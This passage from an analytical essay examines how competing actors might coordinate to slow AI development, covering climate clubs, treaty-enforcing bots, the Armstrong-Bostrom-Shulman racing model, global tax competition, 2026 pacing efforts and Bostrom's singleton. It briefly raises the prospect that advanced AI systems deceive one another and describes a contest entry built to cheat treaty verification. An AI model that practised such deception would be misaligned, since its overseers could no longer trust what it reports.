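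The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar arrangement for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, each region did little without tariffs because it could benefit from the others' efforts. With a carbon price of 25 dollars a tonne, nearly every region joined once the tariff reached a few per cent. At 100 dollars, even a 10 per cent tariff couldn't sustain a large club.

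The same reasoning gives a rough condition for joining a club that practises restraint:

r < g × m

An outsider should join the club if r < mg, where r is the fraction of its income it would give up by practising restraint, g is the fraction it would lose if it could trade with nobody, and m is the club's share of its trade. If g is 10 per cent and m is 90 per cent, the outsider should join as long as restraint costs less than 9 per cent of its income. If m is only 30 per cent, the limit is 3 per cent. The threat of losing trade with the club therefore weakens as the members' share of trade falls, which is a reason to form a club early.

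Exclusion works badly if refusing restraint makes an actor grow faster. Suppose exclusion cuts an outsider's output once by 9 per cent, but the outsider then grows at a rate that doubles its output every year, while restraint lowers the club's growth to nine-tenths of that rate. The outsider makes up its loss relative to the club in about 16 months. To deter the outsider for longer, the club would have to slow the outsider's growth, for instance by withholding new technology or a part that nobody else could make. Even that would fail against an economy whose machines could eventually produce everything it needed.

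A plan by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also relies partly on exclusion from markets. They argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies with common standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, that would make military systems recognisable. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of rich markets. This might reduce fear of attack, but secure actors already lack that fear. Their remaining competition is largely civilian, and the cartel would not restrict it.

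### Whether AI would make promises easier to check

Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly, because each could show the others its code and modify itself so that it had to keep its promises. Bostrom likewise imagines that scanning a mind might prove its permanent commitment to an alliance. Assadi is not convinced, because if future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about themselves from their code than we learn about a person from a brain scan. Technology might also improve deception more than transparency.

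Assadi discusses one way around this, in which rivals build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement between them. Each side would have to trust a machine that the other had helped to design. A 2015 programming contest shows how difficult that could be. Contestants wrote software for a disarmament treaty, which was supposed to confirm that an object was a real nuclear weapon before its owner got credit for dismantling it. The code had to look honest to expert readers but secretly cheat. The winning program changed how much of the measurement it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a weapon. Assadi notes that a programming language in which people can prove mathematically what a program does might have prevented this trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved.

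Another proposal, by Jon Hovi and colleagues, is for countries to deposit large sums when they sign a treaty and lose the money if they break it. That way, nobody has to collect a fine from an unwilling government. The deposit must be worth more than the country could gain by cheating, so if the country's economy is growing fast, the deposit would have to keep growing too.

Secure actors can choose to bind themselves through arrangements such as deposits and treaty bots, but only by giving up some of their security. Other people can take money held in a deposit, and a robot that can compel a state has to operate behind that state's defences.

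### How racing teams choose their safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when teams race to build the first powerful AI without an agreement. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

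Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth se on average. But the team also makes disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en)

or at full safety, if this is more than 1. Teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, or when skill matters less compared with cutting corners.

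Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if every team knows everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 per cent | 19 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 per cent | 44 per cent | 45 per cent |
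| 2 | 1 | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 5 | 1 | 60 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If everyone's capability is public, the leader is careful only when it is far ahead, because it cuts precautions to stay in front of a close rival. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the greatest risks. Extra teams can then reduce the danger when skill matters a lot, because the winner is less likely to be weak. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of skill, at 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

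Inspections aren't necessarily harmful, because inspectors would report how careful the teams are, while the dangerous information in the model concerns how capable they are. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might agree to be safer than each would choose to be alone. They also recommend joint projects and shared discoveries, which would reduce both enmity and the number of teams.

Among secure actors, a disaster might harm only the team that caused it. Suppose the other teams still value the outcome at 1 − e, where e is enmity, whether the winner succeeds or causes a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, the chance of disaster is e times what it would be if a disaster harmed everyone. With five teams, enmity at 0.5 and μ at 2, it falls from 20 per cent to 10. If enmity is 1, security makes no difference, because the teams consider losing as bad as a disaster. Security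 would probably reduce enmity too, since a winner couldn't conquer the losers.

### How countries competed on tax

Countries have competed for companies for decades by lowering taxes on profits, which takes no force. The average official rate around the world fell from about 40 per cent in 1980 to a little under 24 per cent in 2021. The fall in rates overstates what governments lost. In rich countries, revenue from these taxes held up fairly well as a share of output, because governments closed loopholes and profits grew.

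The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a report against harmful tax competition in 1998. It took until October 2021 for 136 countries and territories to agree on a minimum rate of 15 per cent for multinational companies with revenues of at least 750 million euros a year. If a company pays only 5 per cent in a tax haven, its home country can collect the other 10. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The haven then gains little by undercutting other countries, so it has reason to collect the full 15 per cent itself. The European Union, Britain and Japan were among the first to apply the rules, in 2024.

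The United States had its own minimum tax on foreign profits and didn't adopt the new rules. In 2025 Congress considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. In June the other members of the G7, a group of large rich economies, agreed to exempt American multinationals from top-up taxes on profits earned outside the country charging the tax, and the wider group of countries accepted this in January 2026. Countries can still charge American companies the minimum on profits earned in their own territory.

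The minimum tax works without coercion, but governments took more than 20 years to agree on it, and the largest economy then obtained an exemption by threatening taxes of its own. The minimum is also far below the average rate in 1980, and governments can still compete through subsidies and some tax credits. An agreement on AI oversight that came equally late might likewise require only as much oversight as competition had left, and exempt the actor whose participation mattered most. AI developers might also compete in ways the agreement didn't cover.

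### Attempts to pace AI in 2026

AI developers and governments tried several times in 2026 to slow AI development or to prepare for slowing it. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* argued that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

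On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Policymakers' reactions were more mixed, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

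Later that month, according to Axios, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. They also planned a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and the next exchange was due by November. On 29 September six American companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.

The accord had deadlines by December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year. They also promised to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aimed to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. A few companies can evidently agree much faster than nearly 200 countries, but none of these promises limits how fast a company can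 develop AI.

Amodei himself now considered voluntary measures insufficient. In a second essay, on 30 November, he called for federal legislation that would require risk assessments before each new training run and let a regulator ban the release of a dangerous model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, though it continued smaller-scale research. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Anthropic's delay was costly for a company that had gone public only 11 days earlier, but it did not amount to an agreement between companies.

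American officials usually worry that if the US slows down, China won't. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already tested, and sometimes benefit from leaks. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, and the gap might not shrink. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it.

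If this is right, a leader can sometimes slow its followers by slowing itself, without any agreement. Secure actors would get less of this benefit, because their rivals couldn't steal their secrets anyway. Once a follower can make its own discoveries as fast as the leader, the leader can no longer slow it this way.

Fear that somebody else's AI could harm everyone also motivated the 2026 efforts, and secure actors would largely lack that fear. Secure actors who only wanted to preserve a slower way of life would have to persuade others to give up growth for it.

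### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton can control selection, because a country that restrains its own companies still competes with other countries. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can give up some productivity without being outcompeted.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a machine with overwhelming power, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a moral code that people everywhere follow and enforce. A singleton could leave most things alone, as long as it could step in when something threatened it. Assadi treats strong cooperation among many powers as an alternative to world government, but Bostrom would count a sufficiently stable version as a singleton, so their disagreement is partly about words.

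Secure actors could create such an order only by consent, since none of them could conquer the others. Bostrom thinks this is possible, partly because human societies have tended to cooperate on an ever larger scale. Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that it is much easier to imagine nearly every country joining a world government than all of them.

Near-universal agreement might be enough, however. Suppose everyone joins except one actor with a thousandth of the world's wealth. This hold-out's output doubles every year, while restraint slows the members' growth by a tenth. The hold-out would need about 100 years to catch up. If physical limits stopped growth after its output had doubled 30 times, it would still have less than 1 per cent of the total. The agreement would then need to last only until growth stopped and the unclaimed resources had owners. But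 members would have to stay in the agreement until then, even as they saw the hold-out gaining on them, and they would have to claim most of those resources before it did.

### The price of a bargain with a power-maximiser

Actors who want different things can often each gain from a compromise. A power-maximiser is harder to satisfy, because the others would have to give it power. If it expects competition to waste a fifth of all resources and leave it with 60 per cent of the rest, it expects to end up with 48 per cent of the original total and the others with 32. It should still accept any agreement that gives it more than 48 per cent, which would let the others keep up to 52.

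The actors have something to bargain over as long as the race is wasteful and the power-maximiser wants control, not speed for its own sake. But the longer the others wait, the more they have to concede, because the power-maximiser's prospects improve as it grows. The agreement also has to stop it from using its 48 per cent to start competing again.

Assadi considers whether people's values might converge as they learn more, which would make all agreements easier to reach. Some political disputes may turn out to be about facts, and people who reflect carefully may reach similar moral conclusions. Such convergence could help with most rivals, but a power-maximiser that gained nothing by reflecting would have no reason to do it.

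### Tyranny and stagnation

A world order strong enough to control competition could also do great harm. Bostrom acknowledges that creating a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that such a regime might last because its rulers and subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. It could also stop developing its economy and science without falling behind anyone, and this might make it more stable, because preventing all change is easier than judging which changes are dangerous.

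A world government might also decay. Assadi cites Hanson's observation that legal systems, software and companies tend to get worse with age, and that a government without rivals would lack the competition that replaces bad institutions. If it decayed until it broke up, competition would begin again, so even a world government that lasted a million years might control only a small part of the future.

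The acceptable risk of tyranny depends on how bad the alternative is. Suppose a good world order is worth 1, uncontrolled competition 0.3 and permanent tyranny −1. If these were the only possibilities, a world government would be worth trying only if the chance of tyranny was below 35 per cent. If tyranny were worth 0 instead, the limit would be 70 per cent. Nobody has reliable figures for any of this. Assadi adds that if competition determines history more than deliberate choice does, attempts to control competition are less likely to work.

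Assadi suggests that cooperation between many powers may be more promising than a world government. Among secure actors, an agreement to cooperate would be less likely to become a tyranny, because each member could leave and defend itself. The same defences would protect a member that left in order to cheat, and the others could do little except refuse to trade with it.
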